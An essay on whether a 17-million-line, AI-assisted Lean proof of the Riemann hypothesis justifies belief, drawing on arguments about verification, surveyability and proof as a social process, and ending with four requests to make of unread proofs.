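The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ⋯ to complex numbers s. The points where this function is zero determine how the count of primes fluctuates. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann called it very likely that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on the line where the real part of s is ½.

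On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A written version would take about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which reports that Alpöge's initial figure of over 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

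Checking a major proof usually takes months, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained the statement, which experts had vetted. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

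The hypothesis is true, but no person can yet explain the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### Proof as a social process

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. The three were attacking the formal verification of computer programs, which they thought produced proofs too long and dull for anyone to treat this way.

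DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the same case to the October release, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that OpenAI can produce manuscripts at almost no cost, but mathematicians have limited attention and don't owe it to a company that posts files on GitHub. Their three arguments concern specification, regress and utility.

The argument about specification, known as the translation problem, is that a flawless proof may prove the wrong statement. One example is Euler's formula, whose key term took mathematicians about a century to define. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no program can remove this difficulty altogether. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question, and somebody then has to judge whether that version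 is right.

This is a serious problem for a reader who faces hundreds of formal statements at once. It matters much less for the Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote and vetted one short statement before any proof existed. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that definitions of truly interesting theorems will keep changing, so that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, since it is interesting and its definitions have stayed stable.

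The regress argument is that the checker itself needs checking. According to DeMillo and Lipton, a reader has to trust the language model, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They point to the kernel bugs of summer 2026 and warn that one false lemma in a shared library would let anyone prove anything.

The language model doesn't belong on their list, since the kernel checks its proofs like any others. The other worries are real, but the Riemann proof passed several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic employee's proof. This would be troubling if nobody else had repeated the work, but dozens of people compiled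 the files and got the same export.

Human readers aren't obviously safer either, as the forty-year-old error that Axiom Math found in a 1986 proof shows.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. The events of November fit this description. A community gathered, shared computers, compared results and issued a joint announcement, but its members examined the theorem's statement and the checkers, with hardly anyone examining the ideas in the proof.

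DeMillo and Lipton question the utility of even a perfect formal proof. They argue that a reader who can't follow it learns only one bit of information, that it passed. They compare this to learning that a supercomputer has calculated π to the trillionth digit.

### Does an unread proof justify belief?

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible because it gives people grounds for belief that don't depend on anybody's word. In principle, each person can check it alone. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers doing so basically an appeal to authority.

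The obvious reply is that mathematicians have always relied on one another's word. Tanswell and Berg review three attempts to say what a proper mathematical proof offers beyond reliability, and find difficulties with each:

| Standard | What it requires | A hard case | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyability | One person can grasp and verify the whole proof | The classification of finite simple groups is too long for anyone | Fails |
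| Fixability | Experts could easily correct any errors without substantial new mathematics | A proof that contains errors is, strictly speaking, no proof | Unclear, since no expert knows the argument |
| Transferability | An expert becomes convinced just by considering each step | The computer's part of the four-colour proof has too many steps | Holds at most in principle |

The Riemann proof does badly by these standards, but so do some theorems that mathematicians accept.

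Tanswell and Berg's own first argument resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Any finite record of how somebody uses a word fits more than one rule. A language model could use "prime" exactly as mathematicians do in every case so far and differently in the next one, so nobody can be sure that it has the same concept. This is a fair worry about proofs in prose, but it applies much less to a Lean proof, because the definition in the file fixes what "prime" means, whatever the model learned in training.

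Their second argument, which they call the "reverse centaur", is that checking a model's proof is harder than checking a person's, so human checking can't supply the justification that the proof lacked. One reason to agree is that a model can write fluently whether or not it is right. They also deny that language models are neutral tools that let mathematicians carry on as before. This seems right whatever one thinks of their views on justification, since checking machine proofs is a different job from looking for a proof.

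*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares proofs with programs. Nobody can look at the numbers inside a chess-playing neural network and say what insight lets it beat a grandmaster, but everybody accepts that it is a program. According to *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»* (Alonso, 2026), Nesterov concludes by separating results that are "simply correct" from those that people have understood, and calls only the second group "mathematically proved". Nesterov fears that mathematicians who put efficiency first could permanently lose mathematical thinking.

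The Oxford mathematician András Juhász is more welcoming. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, he argues that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers who turn down a cure from an AI because they value the experience of running experiments. He thinks that if mathematical problems matter to the public, mathematicians who want to keep AI from working on them owe the public a reason.

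This is a persuasive argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that an unreadable proof is good enough. Juhász means a proof that people can both check and read, so that they can study its techniques. Alpöge's release doesn't yet meet that description. On this point Juhász is closer to De Toffoli and Duede than he may appear.

Asking whether a 17-million-line file counts as a proof is a bit like asking whether a star counts as a polygon. The file is enough for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but it isn't yet much use to someone who wants a method for the next problem.

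### What correctness is good for by itself

The comparison with the digits of π is too harsh, because other people's work can depend on whether a theorem is true. Tanswell and Berg mention the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is probably prime. Each trial uses a number called the base. A prime passes every trial, and a composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible bases. If the bases are chosen at random, a composite number's chance of passing 20 trials is below one in a trillion.

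The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, turns this into certainty. If it is true, every odd composite number n fails for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². For a number with 100 digits, that is at most about 106,000 bases. Yates notes that Alpöge's proof covers the generalized hypothesis too, so anyone who tries all these bases and finds no failure now has a proof that the number is prime, even without reading any of the Lean code. The practical gain is small because another method has given certainty without the hypothesis since 2002, but many other theorems also assume the Riemann hypothesis.

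DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through mathematics systematically removing such conditions, and that the conditional theorems were valid anyway. They are right that the theorems were valid, but a person who wants to know whether a particular number is prime cares about the conclusion, which can now be proved without the condition.

Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand a result is to make it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. He doesn't need a calculator to reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. That reason rules out every even answer for every pair of odd numbers, whereas a calculator would correct only this one.

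Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Cauchy's proof that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum is a good example of why correctness isn't necessary. On the usual reading, the proof was wrong, but it led Seidel to uniform convergence.

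In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that took only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory to prove. A machine could have checked that proof, but the hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of these definitions later became the key to solving a classical problem.

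It doesn't seem to matter for this purpose whether a person or a machine had the idea. OpenAI says its AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. In that case, mathematicians had a written argument to study.

### Could AI critics do the reading?

An AI system can already do some of what Lakatos's pupils do with a proof. It can delete a condition and recheck the proof, merge two nearly identical lemmas, or look for a shorter way to get from one lemma to another. Alpöge remarked that most of his proof is probably unnecessary, so these changes might shorten it a great deal, and Lean would catch any mistakes made along the way.

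Finding a better concept is harder, and there isn't much evidence that AI systems can do it. Colton's program HR invented concepts twenty years ago, but it couldn't identify which of them would interest a mathematician. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in August 2026 that the company's model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the steps of Alpöge's proof across mathematical fields and concludes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador isn't a mathematician and made the map by automated analysis.

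This is weak evidence that AI systems can't form good concepts. Brown was describing one model in August, and the Riemann proof could contain a valuable definition that nobody has noticed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and finds that the two are more likely to differ when the proof is complex. An unfamiliar style might lead to new concepts or only make the proofs harder to read.

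Uniform convergence turned out to be useful in other proofs, which suggests a better test for a definition that an AI introduces in a proof. Researchers could give the definition to provers working on unrelated problems and see whether they solve more problems than provers without it. Some of the provers should be different models, or people, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots.

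A definition could pass this test with machines and still mean nothing to people. One could check whether it helps people by asking mathematicians who have studied it to reconstruct the proof, which is roughly Buzzard's standard. Terence Tao did something similar when he derived the Jacobian counterexample from the multiplication of polynomials. McBurnett quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians should give more credit for such work and less for being first, so that a theorem is eventually "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

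### What to ask of an unread proof

A referee, or anyone who wants to build on an unread proof, can't read 17 million lines but can reasonably ask the proof's producer for four things.

The first is a readable outline, with the main definitions, perhaps a few dozen lemmas, and the reason each lemma leads to the next. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform that includes such an outline from the start. People review the goal, the definitions and the milestone lemmas, and AI agents are free to fill in the rest. Each lemma in the outline should point to the Lean theorem it describes, because a language model can easily write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the proof.

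Somebody should also be able to defend the outline. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and take questions from the floor. This seems a modest request, since the meeting accepts all reasonable abstracts. In an earlier case, Claude found a lesser result about the zeta function, and Anthropic says Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Claude's paper names two mathematicians who studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it.

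The second request is for an explanation of what each hypothesis does and which lemmas use it. The third is for a counterexample, for each hypothesis, showing that the theorem fails without it. If nobody can find one, the producer should admit that the hypothesis may be unnecessary.

Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis must use particular properties of the zeta function, even though the hypothesis has no list of conditions to delete. Two such properties are a symmetry that relates the function's values at s and 1 − s, and Euler's formula for the function as a product with one factor for each prime. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that has a similar symmetry but no such product, and some of its zeros lie off the critical line. An argument that uses only the symmetry therefore can't prove the Riemann hypothesis.

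Anyone who outlines Alpöge's proof should be able to point to the step that fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. If every step in the outline seems to work for that function too, the outline is missing something essential, even though Lean has accepted the full proof.

The fourth request is a record of failed attempts. Like the counterexamples that textbooks leave out, failed attempts can explain why a definition has the form it does. Their number also affects how far to trust a proof that Lean hasn't checked. Suppose a model produces 300 correct proofs and 3,700 faulty ones, and a reviewer accepts all the correct ones but misses the fault in 2% of the others. The reviewer then accepts 74 faulty proofs, about a fifth of all those accepted. If the model had produced only 100 faulty proofs, the same reviewer would have accepted two.

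Shaw (2026), in *Openai Mathematics release spans 722 manuscripts across 372 families*, reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases want companies to disclose prompts and computing costs. OpenAI published estimates of the computing it used, statistics on the problems it attempted, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It has also promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding AI results. The statistics help with the reviewer's calculation, but there are only ten summaries for about 4,000 problems, and a mathematician who wants to know why an approach failed on a problem without a summary will probably have to try that approach again.
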